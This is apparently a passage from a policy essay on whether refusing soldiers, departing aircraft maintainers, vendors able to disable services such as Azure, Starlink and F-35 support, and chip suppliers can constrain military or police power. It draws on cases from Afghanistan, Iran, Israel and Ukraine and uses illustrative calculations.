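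Others have asked for legal advice. Frank Rosenblatt of the Orders Project, which puts troops in touch with lawyers, told NPR that callers included staff officers with legal, intelligence or targeting expertise and at least one drone pilot. In the interview, republished by Michigan Public as *U.S. military members fear personal legal blowback tied to boat strikes* (2025), he said superiors had pressured some officers who declined to endorse strikes. Steve Woolford, a counsellor at another hotline, described to USA Today four callers involved in the strikes, including one who had helped plan a strike and two who had been ordered to carry one out. He did not know of anyone who had refused.

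Their caution is understandable, because someone who refuses may immediately lose their job and face charges, while a court could take months or years to decide whether the order was legal. Obeying looks much safer, since the Justice Department wrote a classified memo arguing that the troops were not in legal jeopardy, according to TPT's *Military personnel seek advice on whether orders are legal*, and the president could pardon them in advance. The latest reported strike, on 30 November 2026, killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

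The war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, led more troops to try to leave the military. The Center on Conscience and War, which helps troops leave as conscientious objectors, took on about 140 clients in the first six months, compared with about 50 in a normal year, according to Raw Story's *'They are scared'* (2026). *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis* (Mann-Shafir, 2026) reports that many cited the bombing of a school in Minab on the first day. The center has not published a breakdown of its clients' jobs, so it is unclear how many were drone crews or analysts. The three objectors Mann-Shafir interviewed were doctors.

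Applying for conscientious objector status is a slow way to refuse, even when the application is approved. Joy Metzler, an Air Force engineer who left as an objector in 2025, waited eight months for a decision and owed more than $150,000 for her education, according to The War Horse. A military can attack thousands of targets in eight months. Applicants must also oppose war in any form, which excludes an analyst who objects only to a particular war or strike.

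### Fewer people and less time

The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with the help of Maven Smart System, software made by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says this was ten times what was possible before the system. Maven combines information from satellites, drones and other sources, and AI models mark possible targets for analysts to check. A user can then compare available aircraft or weapons, order a strike and watch the result in the same program.

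Automation reduces the number of people involved in choosing targets. According to CSIS, an Army unit using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The unit had about 20 people, and the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. Suppose that one person in a hundred would refuse to take part in an illegal campaign or would tell a journalist about it. A cell of 2,000 would have about 20 such people, while a cell of 20 would have an 82 percent chance of having none.

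The remaining staff would also have much less time to notice a mistake. If a cell of 20 handled 1,000 targets in a day, with half its members on duty at any time, it would have about 14 minutes of one person's time for each target, compared with 24 hours for a cell of 2,000. This is only an illustration, because the military can prepare many targets before a war and divide the work among several cells. But the pace in Iran remained high. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

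Military videos in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* appear to show Reaper drones firing missiles at ground targets and parked aircraft. Even with automation, these drones still had human crews who could refuse to fire. But a crew that receives a target from Maven may not have spent days watching it, and may have little basis for questioning the analysts who approved it.

A few refusals would leave a team of 20 short-handed, but the military would have many possible replacements. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, though not all of them can select targets. Maven therefore lets a commander run a large bombing campaign with a small team, without depending on the particular people in it.

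## When maintainers and contractors leave

A drone crew can stop a strike at once by refusing to fire, but a walkout by mechanics takes longer to have an effect. Aircraft can still take off the next morning, and the commander learns only gradually how much the force depended on the mechanics. The best evidence of how long this takes comes from air forces that lost their foreign technicians. Governments or employers usually withdrew these technicians, rather than the technicians refusing to work, but aircraft deteriorate without repairs whatever the reason they left.

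### How a fleet decays

An aircraft needs an inspection after a set number of flying hours. Skipping one rarely has an immediate effect, so a commander in trouble will be tempted to skip it. But small cracks and leaks then grow until they need major repairs. The stock of spare parts also shrinks, and the people who knew how to order more may have left. Some faults are hard to find without the manufacturer's diagnostic software. If the contractors took it with them, the remaining mechanics may have to swap parts until the fault disappears, which uses up the stock even faster.

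The next step is cannibalization, which means stripping one aircraft to repair others. The United States gave Afghanistan 16 G222 transport planes, and by September 2012 mechanics had stripped six of them to keep nine others in service. Even so, between zero and three planes could fly on any given day, according to POGO, an American watchdog group.

Breakdowns also lead to more breakdowns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* describes how, as some Afghan aircraft broke down in 2021, crews flew the others harder and went longer between inspections. Suppose 20 aircraft share 1,000 flying hours a month and each needs an inspection every 100 hours. Each is then due for one every two months. If only ten can fly and the workload stays the same, each is due every month. The crews also get less rest, and tired people make mistakes that cause more damage.

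### The Afghan Air Force

The United States spent $8.5 billion on Afghanistan's air forces from 2010 on, but foreign contractors did most of the maintenance. In January 2021 the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US government watchdog, warned the Pentagon in a classified audit that the force could not sustain itself without the contractors. *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), the public version of the audit, reports that Afghans did 95 percent of the maintenance on their Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters but 40 percent or less on every other type of aircraft. The Afghans also relied completely on contractors for parts supply and technical support, according to a Pentagon report covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD*.

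The Afghan air force's staffing figures did not show how much it depended on contractors. In May 2020 it had filled 745 of its 770 posts for aircraft mechanics. But in September 2019 contractors did all the maintenance on its UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters, even though 152 air force staff held maintenance jobs for them. SIGAR found that the air force had given some people these jobs only so that they would receive the pay.

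American decisions had made the problem worse. Afghans had known the Mi-17 helicopter since the Soviet occupation, and US advisers expected them to maintain it without help by 2019. The Pentagon then began replacing it with the more complex Black Hawk, partly because of tensions with Russia, which delayed self-sufficiency until at least 2030. US advisers could also fly only in C-130 transport planes that an American-certified mechanic had approved. Cunningham and Windrem explain in *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?* that this rule kept Afghans from working on the planes.

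New mechanics took years to train. A recruit had to learn English, complete 600 hours of basic instruction abroad, and then work for 18 to 24 months before starting intermediate training. The NATO command that advised the air force estimated in January 2021 that, without contractors, no type of aircraft would remain effective in combat for more than a few months, which was much less time than it took to train new mechanics.

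The February 2020 agreement between the US and the Taliban required the contractors to leave. The audit recommended finishing a plan for their departure, and the commands responsible agreed. President Joe Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021. Figures in SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2021) show that most of the contractors left in May and June.

| Aircraft | Maintenance done by Afghans, 2020 | Contract mechanics, April 2021 | Contract mechanics, June 2021 |
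|---|---|---|---|
| UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter | None | 198 | 56 |
| MD-530 attack helicopter | 20% | 106 | 26 |
| C-208 transport and AC-208 attack planes | 40% | 41 | 12 |
| A-29 attack plane | 30% or less | 39 | 3 |
| C-130 transport plane | None | 25 | 4 |
| Mi-17 helicopter | 95% | Not reported | 66 |

Excluding those who worked on Mi-17s, the number of contractors fell from 409 to 101. The Pentagon planned to make up for the loss with repairs in other countries, a foreign parts depot and advice by video call. John Sopko, the inspector general, doubted that video would be enough and pointed out that only 30 percent of Afghans had electricity around the clock (Losey 2021, *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?*).

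Five of the seven types of aircraft became less ready in June. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly dropped from 77 percent in April and May to 39 percent, and the share of AC-208s fell from 93 to 63 percent.

### What the June figures can and cannot show

These figures can be read as a constant monthly rate of loss. If a share s of the ready aircraft stays ready each month, readiness after t months is R × s^t, where R is the starting level. For the Black Hawks, s is 39/77, or about 0.51, so their readiness would have roughly halved each month, to 20 percent in July and 10 percent in August. For the AC-208s, s is about 0.68, which gives 43 percent in July and 29 percent in August.

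But these projections rest on a single month's fall, and the contractors' departure was only one cause. SIGAR attributes the fall to the withdrawal and the Taliban offensive together. Fighting and accidents damaged aircraft. American air support had largely ended, so Afghan ground troops asked their own air force for more help, and every type of aircraft was flying at least 25 percent past its recommended maintenance intervals. But total flying hours from April to June were almost the same as in the previous quarter, so the strain may have come less from extra flying than from late maintenance and fewer working aircraft.

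In June, 56 contractors were still working on the Black Hawks, so that month's figures also do not show what happens when all the contractors leave. They had switched from training Afghans to doing repairs, which probably kept readiness higher for a while but left Afghans less prepared to maintain the aircraft later.

The AC-208 and Black Hawk fleets both lost just over 70 percent of their contract mechanics, though the AC-208 figure also includes the C-208. The AC-208 had more than enough qualified Afghan mechanics at all three skill levels, while the Black Hawk had none at the upper two. Readiness fell by about a third for the AC-208 and by half for the Black Hawk, which suggests that trained local staff slowed the decline but could not prevent it. The evidence is weak, however, because Afghanistan had only ten AC-208s, and that fleet's whole drop amounts to three aircraft.

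The state collapsed before anyone could see how long the air force would last. Its planes were still bombing the Taliban in July, according to *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout* (Gannon, 2022). From 6 August the Taliban took 33 of the 34 provinces in ten days, often through negotiated surrenders. Many soldiers had gone months without pay. Afghan pilots flew nearly a quarter of the country's military aircraft abroad, so the air force lost them faster than it could have through lack of maintenance.

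Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told the inspector general that 60 percent of the Black Hawks could no longer fly within "a matter of months". Sadat had reason to blame the Americans, but his estimate fits the June figure. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) found that the loss of aircraft left isolated bases without ammunition or a way to evacuate the wounded. It also lists broken morale, political interference in the army and the lack of a national security plan among the causes of the collapse. The contractors' departure therefore hastened the defeat, but a fully working air force might not have saved an army that had stopped fighting.

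The contractors also took knowledge of the supply system with them. Afghans had little access to the American-designed inventory database even before the withdrawal and almost none afterwards, according to former officials, so a ministry could have the right part in a warehouse without knowing it.

### How Iran kept its F-14s flying

Iran seemed at least as dependent as Afghanistan when it lost its American technicians in the 1979 revolution. It had received 79 F-14 Tomcats, among the most complicated fighters of their time, and the United States soon cut off spare parts. Iraq invaded in September 1980, and Iran used the F-14s throughout the eight-year war, although many American officials had expected them to be useless within a short time.

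Estimates of how many of Iran's F-14s could fly in the 1980s range from fewer than ten to several dozen. Iran reportedly flew 25 at once in a parade over Tehran in February 1985. If so, even if all 79 had been ready in 1979, the number able to fly had fallen by an average of at most about 17 percent a year, whereas the Black Hawks' readiness halved in a month. Iranian F-14s escorted Russian bombers in 2015, 36 years after the Americans left. By then Iran had perhaps 40 F-14s, and probably far fewer that could fly.

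Iran managed this partly because it had sent many technicians to the United States for training before the revolution and had its own aircraft repair company. It also inherited a large stock of American parts, although its staff reportedly struggled at first with the computerized inventory. Mechanics stripped some F-14s to repair others, and workshops learned to copy components. Agents bought more parts on the black market, some of them from American military surplus. Because of this trade, the Pentagon stopped selling surplus F-14 parts in 2007 and had many of its retired F-14s shredded.

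No reliable figure exists for what all this cost, but smuggled parts were expensive. During the Iran–Contra affair of the mid-1980s, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran, Iranian buyers complained that they were paying several times the list price for missile parts. Iran kept a useful part of its fleet, but the air force was less capable than the one it had bought. It had to ration flights, and as its long-range Phoenix missiles ran short, engineers tried to adapt a missile designed for ground launchers.

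### Iraq and Saudi Arabia

Iraq's F-16 fighters are a less extreme case, because the contractors left more than once and the state survived. Iraq bought 36 F-16s and relied on American contractors at Balad air base to maintain them. Contractors evacuated the base in January 2020, when tensions rose after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Reports later that year described most of the fleet as unable to fly, though they also blamed mismanagement. In May 2021 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, withdrew its team of about 70 people from Balad after rocket attacks.

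Iraqi F-16s were bombing Islamic State targets again in later years, with foreign contractors still supporting the programme. A government that temporarily loses its maintainers may thus lose months of air power even though it keeps its aircraft. That loss matters more to a government whose capital is under attack than to one fighting scattered insurgents.

The boldest claim about maintainers concerns Saudi Arabia, and nobody has tested it. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA analyst, said in 2016 that the United States and Britain could end the Saudi bombing of Yemen almost immediately because the Saudi air force could not operate without their support. In 2019 a former employee of the British arms company BAE Systems told Channel 4 that without the company's staff, all Saudi jets would be grounded within seven to 14 days.

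The estimate implies a much faster decline than in Afghanistan, where some aircraft were still flying two months after most contractors had left. It might be right for sustained bombing, which wears out aircraft quickly, but it seems too short for the whole force to be grounded. Saudi Arabia could save its best jets for a few missions, strip others for parts and offer high salaries to mechanics from elsewhere. BAE also employs many Saudi nationals, who would not necessarily leave with their British colleagues.

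The United States did end one form of help in November 2018, when it stopped refuelling the Saudi-led coalition's aircraft in mid-air. The bombing continued. But Saudi Arabia had its own tanker aircraft, which made refuelling easier to replace than maintenance, so the episode shows only that some support is less essential than it looks.

### Why some air forces last longer

Time probably explains much of the difference between Iran and Afghanistan. Iran had more than a year between the Americans' departure and the Iraqi invasion, while the Afghans lost their contractors in the middle of an offensive. A country can leave half its aircraft in the hangar while mechanics learn to repair them if it is at peace, but not if it needs every aircraft immediately.

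Simple equipment helps, as the Mi-17 shows, but it is not essential. The F-14 was demanding, yet Iran kept some flying because it had trained people and a stock of parts. Either one alone may not be enough. The Afghans had plenty of qualified mechanics for the AC-208, but its readiness still fell, possibly because parts were late or because aircraft came back with damage that local workshops could not repair.

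The number of aircraft a ruler needs matters as much as the number that can fly. Losing two-thirds of a fleet may be disastrous in a war against another state, but a ruler who only wants to frighten unarmed protesters might manage with the remaining third, and could keep it flying for years by stripping the grounded aircraft for parts.

Foreign contractors are also easier to withdraw than local staff. The US military depends heavily on contractors too, according to Defense One's *Declassified Report Details Afghan Air Force Reliance on Contractors*, but most of them are American, so a foreign government cannot order them home. They could still refuse to work, but they would have to make that decision themselves and face the consequences in their own country.

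### Do cheap drones escape the problem?

Maintainers are probably not a chokepoint for small attack drones like those used in Ukraine. These drones have few moving parts, and one that explodes on its target never needs an overhaul. A technician can learn to assemble and repair them in weeks instead of years, so if the technicians refuse to work, a ruler can train others before the force deteriorates.

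A force that loses drones quickly depends on its stock and on new deliveries from the factory. The London think tank RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, a stock of 50,000 would last about five months after deliveries stopped, even if the technicians stayed loyal. Suppliers of drones and their components would therefore have considerable leverage in such a war.

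They would have much less leverage over a police state. If its police lost 200 drones a month, the same 50,000 drones would last more than 20 years at that rate. The batteries would wear out sooner, and protesters might learn to jam the radio links, so the police would still need new batteries and software, but they could wait far longer for them than an army at war could.

Watching a whole city around the clock takes more than cheap drones. It requires reusable aircraft or a network of cameras, and both need repairs. Until robots can do those repairs, a ruler who wants constant surveillance will need more maintainers than one who only wants to launch strikes.

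## Vendors' power to switch off or stop updating

Remote disablement is a supplier's ability to switch off a product or service from a distance after delivery. A supplier that still runs part of the product can sometimes do this within minutes from another continent, whereas mechanics who walk out may need weeks to ground a fleet. In recent years, a cloud company and a satellite internet company have both used remote disablement against armed forces.

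### Four ways to cut off a customer

A cloud company keeps customers' data and runs their programs in its own data centres. If it closes an account, the customer loses access at once. A communications network operator can likewise stop carrying traffic from one terminal or a whole region.

Software and machines on the customer's premises are harder to stop, but some work only with a valid licence or key from the vendor. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had stolen farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. When the machinery reached Chechnya, it would not run because someone had locked it remotely, though the thieves could still sell it for parts.

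A machine that rarely goes online may keep working until its licence expires. Suppose each drone in a police fleet needs a new licence every 30 days, and the renewal dates are spread evenly over the month. If the vendor stops renewing licences, a third of the drones stop working within ten days and all of them within 30. The police can use that time to look for a programmer who can remove the licence check.

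The slowest method is to withhold updates or the data a weapon needs for its missions. The product still works, but it gets worse as faults go unrepaired and enemies change their tactics.

| Method | Who can act | Time to take effect | How the customer can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a cloud account | Cloud company | Minutes | Copies on its own servers or with a second supplier |
| Cutting a communications link | Network operator | Minutes | Other radios, cables or networks; terminals registered under false names |
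| Revoking a licence or key | Software or equipment vendor | From minutes to the licence's expiry date | Keeping the product offline; breaking the lock |
| Withholding updates or mission data | Manufacturer, often with its government | Usually months or years | Writing its own software and data |

A government can also order a company under its jurisdiction to do any of these things. Customers who run everything on their own servers are the best protected, partly because the vendor may not know what they are doing. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own machines.

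### Microsoft and the archive of phone calls

Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit, began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2022. Intelligence sources cited in Berger's *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (2025) said the unit had concluded that its own infrastructure could not hold an entire population's calls. The project's unofficial slogan was "a million calls per hour", according to Reason's *Israel Used Microsoft To Build a Massive Domestic Eavesdropping System* (2025).

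By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure servers in the Netherlands. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that not all of it necessarily belonged to Unit 8200. GeekWire reports that the archive of calls held up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said that officers used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

Some Microsoft employees had been demanding for months that the company end its work for the Israeli military. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, interrupted speeches at the company's developer conference in May 2025, including chief executive Satya Nadella's. That month Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza.

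The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed the archive on 6 August. Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The protests continued, and on 20 August police arrested 20 people on the company's campus, including current and former employees. A week later protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* reports that a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest over the protests.

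On 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the Israeli defence ministry used.

Microsoft had not looked at the stored data, because it promises customers not to do so in such investigations. The reviewers instead used the company's financial statements, internal documents and emails. These showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands, but could not directly show what the files contained. Smith thanked The Guardian, some of whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based group in Seattle, criticized Microsoft because a newspaper, rather than the company's own human rights checks, had found the misuse. A vendor that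 respects its customers' privacy may be able to stop a surveillance programme but not know it exists.

The ministry kept most of what it bought from Microsoft. The company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and its final report on the case, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms that Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI tools, including translation.

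### Where the archive went

No Azure for Apartheid called the decision "an unprecedented, but insufficient, win for our campaign", and Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) called it an important first step. Officials in the Israeli military (IDF) told local media that Unit 8200 had expected the move and backed up its data, and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF".

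Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the August article, which gave the unit time to prepare. The unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and The Guardian's sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud service. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions about this. Copying 8,000 terabytes in 50 days requires an average speed of about 15 gigabits per second, which is feasible for a large data centre. If Microsoft had acted without warning on the day of the article, the unit might have lost much of the archive.

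More recent evidence casts some doubt on the officials' claim. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, published in October 2026, reports that a document from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, has caused problems for the American prosecution of a Gazan man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The Shin Bet collected 50 recordings of his calls and gave six to the FBI, but according to the document, Israeli authorities have been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the storage. The backup may have missed these files, or Israel may have copies that are good enough for intelligence work but are not the originals that a court wants to authenticate.

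The dispute has also changed where the ministry buys its cloud services. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved a significant part of their systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry and Microsoft reportedly want to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

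Amazon and Google won Israel's main government cloud contract, Nimbus, in 2021. Globes reports that people in the industry believe the companies' agreements make it hard for them to cancel services on their own initiative. Microsoft's refusal has therefore made the ministry more dependent on two companies that may have given up much of their power to refuse. A year after the arrests, organizers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its remaining ties, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

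### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has connected Ukrainian troops since the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion. They use it to direct drones, gather intelligence and communicate where there are no secure networks. Ukraine's military has acquired hundreds of thousands of terminals, according to Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* (2026).

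This gave Musk influence over Ukrainian operations. In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that the area had never had coverage and that SpaceX had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction.

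Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk did order a shutdown later that month, in areas including parts of the Kherson region, while Ukraine was trying to retake them. Engineers carried out the order, and at least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine still recaptured the town in November. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

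In 2026 SpaceX used the same power against Russia, this time in agreement with Ukraine. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals at the front, and in late 2025 they began mounting them on drones. A satellite link is hard to jam and lets an operator steer a drone from far away. One of these drones, the Molniya, is cheap, made partly of plywood and foam, and has a usual range of about 30 kilometres. In January, such drones, connected through Starlink, hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).

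The first countermeasure, in place by 31 January, cut off any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. The Insider reports that on 2 February the Ukrainian defence minister announced a list of approved terminals and said all others would lose service. Ukrainian soldiers had to register theirs through a military computer system, and civilians through public service centres or a government website.

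The effects appeared within days. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) reports that a source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian forces were having trouble with communications and were attacking less in some areas. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* reports that a Ukrainian government communications centre claimed assaults had stopped. Both claims come from the Ukrainian side, although Russian military bloggers also complained about the block.

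Three weeks later, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit distant supply routes. But it did not expect the attacks to end, because Russia also had longer-range glide bombs, larger drones that carry smaller ones, and networks in which drones relay each other's signals. Kolomychenko expected communications to slow and coordination to weaken, but did not expect command to collapse, since Russian troops still had military radios and fibre-optic cables. Some troops were also trying to recruit Ukrainians to register terminals for them.

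Russia lost more from this cut-off than Unit 8200 apparently did from Microsoft's. It had little time to prepare and no comparable service to switch to. Gonets, a Russian satellite system in development since the 1990s, is so slow that it can send only short text messages.

### The F-35's alleged kill switch

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. European newspapers then asked whether it could also switch off the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies. The Pentagon office in charge of the F-35 said "There is no kill switch" in a statement quoted in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. Belgium's defence chief said there was no indication of one, and the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets remotely. All of them had reasons to reassure the public, since they were selling the jets or had ordered them. But Trevithick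 and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, also found no evidence of a remote off-switch.

They argue that the United States does not need one. Many of the jet's electronic components are sealed, and customers must send them to designated facilities for repair. Nearly all operators get software updates and manage maintenance through an American-controlled computer network, which also loads mission data files. These files describe enemy air defences and help the pilot avoid them. An American unit programs them for foreign customers, who pay for the work but may not run independent tests outside the continental United States.

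Without updates, an F-35 could still fly but would become much less able to fight, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025). Nobody knows how long the decline would take, because the United States has never cut off a country that was already flying the jet. Spare parts might run out quickly, since an air force that suddenly lost American support would probably have few in stock. GAO's *F-35 SUSTAINMENT* (2026) found that America's own F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal year 2021 and 44 percent in 2025, a fall partly caused by parts shortages. Iran kept its F-14s flying with smuggled and copied parts, but Trevithick and Rogoway think this would be extremely difficult with the F-35.

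Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested another way out in February 2026, saying it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. This would mean breaking the software locks so that the Netherlands could install its own updates. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, replies that a jailbreak would not provide spare parts and could easily lead the United States to stop supplying them.

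Israel reduced its dependence by negotiating before it needed to. It is the only country known to have the right to operate its F-35s outside the American network, and it can install its own software and do major maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. Turkey had no such protection when the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles, and it never received the jets it had paid for.

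F-35 mission data files matter most against an enemy with radars and missiles. If a government used the jets to bomb rebels who had no air defences, withholding the files would do little to protect the rebels. A shortage of parts would eventually ground the jets whatever their targets were.

### Who decides inside the company

Top executives made or announced the decisions to cut off service in these cases. An engineer with access to the controls could in principle cut off service alone, but a colleague could restore it, and the engineer would risk dismissal and prosecution. Engineers can also refuse to carry out a shutdown, though in Reuters' account of the Kherson order they complied.

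Refusing to work affects each of the four methods differently. A cloud account usually keeps running when engineers stop working, at least until something breaks, so somebody with authority has to close it. Updates need continual work, so the people who write them can withhold them by stopping. Workers therefore have the most independent power over withholding updates, which is the slowest of the four methods.

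A vendor's employees may also disagree about whom to refuse. Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that Microsoft's internal inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the Israeli military. The inquiry found that several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists there. Colleagues in Israel therefore had personal reasons to keep the contracts going while employees in the United States were demanding an end to them.

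Governments can overrule both executives and workers. The US government decides who may have an F-35, even if Lockheed Martin disagrees. Berger suggests that American lawmakers could consider giving the federal government a say when a technology company wants to cut off a security agency. European law, by contrast, puts pressure on vendors to cut customers off. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has asked Ireland's data protection regulator to act against Microsoft over the phone archive. A vendor is probably a weaker check on its own government than on a foreign one, because its own government can retaliate more easily, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

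A vendor's veto also serves the vendor's interests. Microsoft stopped the services that had become a legal and public embarrassment but kept the rest of the business, although protesters wanted it to end all its military work for Israel. In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked.

It is hard to tell how much the protests contributed to the cut-off. The campaign claims its sustained pressure made the decision possible, while Smith stressed The Guardian's reporting. The timing supports Smith, since months of protest had produced only a review that found no wrongdoing, and Microsoft cut off the services seven weeks after the article. But The Guardian's evidence included leaked Microsoft documents, and whoever leaked them may have done more to stop the surveillance than any employee could have by refusing to work.

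Microsoft has since given employees a way to report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how customers use its technology. Managers still decide whether to act on the reports.

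## Control over chips and components

A chip maker can refuse to sell a customer more chips, but unlike a cloud company, it usually cannot cut off the customer's use of those it already has. Refusing to sell matters only if the buyer has few other suppliers, which is true for the most advanced chips but much less true for the ordinary ones inside a drone.

### Why so few firms can make advanced chips

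The chips that train and run large AI models depend on a handful of companies. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer but has no chip factories. It relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

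A new chip factory can cost more than $20 billion, which keeps most competitors out. Experience may matter even more. Making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps, and, as in Kremer's model, one bad step can ruin the product. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the chips work, but at 99.9 percent only about 37 percent do. A newcomer who bought all the right machines might still need years to learn to use them well.

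A government that has one of these firms on its territory can disrupt the whole supply chain. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The United States also applies its export rules to many chips from foreign factories, on the grounds that the factories use American technology.

The industry's employees have much less of this power. A worker who tests microcontrollers in Malaysia cannot tell which will end up in a drone and which in a washing machine, so a strike would hold up both. Governments can embargo a single country, but they rarely do so to protect the people its police are watching. The United States adopted its chip controls mainly to slow a military rival, and it sometimes trades them away. In December 2025, President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

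### Stock and flow

An embargo stops new chips but leaves the buyer with its existing stock. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 drones and cannot replace any. If the force loses 5 percent of its remaining drones each month, it has about 5,400 after a year. If it loses 1 percent a month, it still has about 8,860.

The first rate might be typical of a war, and the second of quiet policing at home. If the ruler needs at least 3,000 drones, the embargo takes just under two years to work at the wartime rate and ten years at the policing rate.

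Smuggling widens the difference. Suppose smugglers bring in enough parts for 100 new drones a month. The fleet then shrinks or grows towards the size at which monthly losses equal deliveries, which is 100 divided by the monthly loss rate.

| Monthly losses | New drones a month | After one year | After two years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5,400 | 2,920 | None |
| 5% | 100 | 6,320 | 4,340 | 2,000 |
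| 1% | None | 8,860 | 7,860 | None |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The same trickle of parts that leaves an army with a fifth of its drones lets the police keep all of theirs.

Chips in data centres also last a long time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faulty processors and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost less than 1 percent of its chips a month. A ruler who already has a data centre for matching faces could probably run it for years under an embargo, though it would fall behind newer ones.

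### Foreign parts in Russian drones

By contrast, an army uses up attack drones as it fights, so Russia should be very vulnerable to the export bans that Western governments imposed or tightened in 2022. Russia planned to build about 11,000 strike drones in August 2026 alone, according to Ukrainian intelligence officials cited in TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*.

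Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, describes a Ukrainian intelligence report on a jet-powered Geran-4, one of Russia's newer drone models, that came down in the Kyiv region on 12 August. The wreckage contained nearly 100 non-Russian components, most of them attributed to American companies. Markings on twelve of them showed when they were made: two in 2024, three in 2025 and seven in 2026. The newest were timing chips made in March, so they went from the factory to a Russian drone over Ukraine in about five months.

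American companies made more than three-quarters of the electronic components in the Geran-4's onboard computer, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (2026). Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026) reports that they also made 28 of the 37 foreign parts that Ukrainian intelligence listed for Kometa, a jam-resistant Russian navigation device. Chinese parts are common in Russian weapons too, according to Zakharchenko's *Ukraine Says Chinese Components Still Found in Russian Weapons* (2026).

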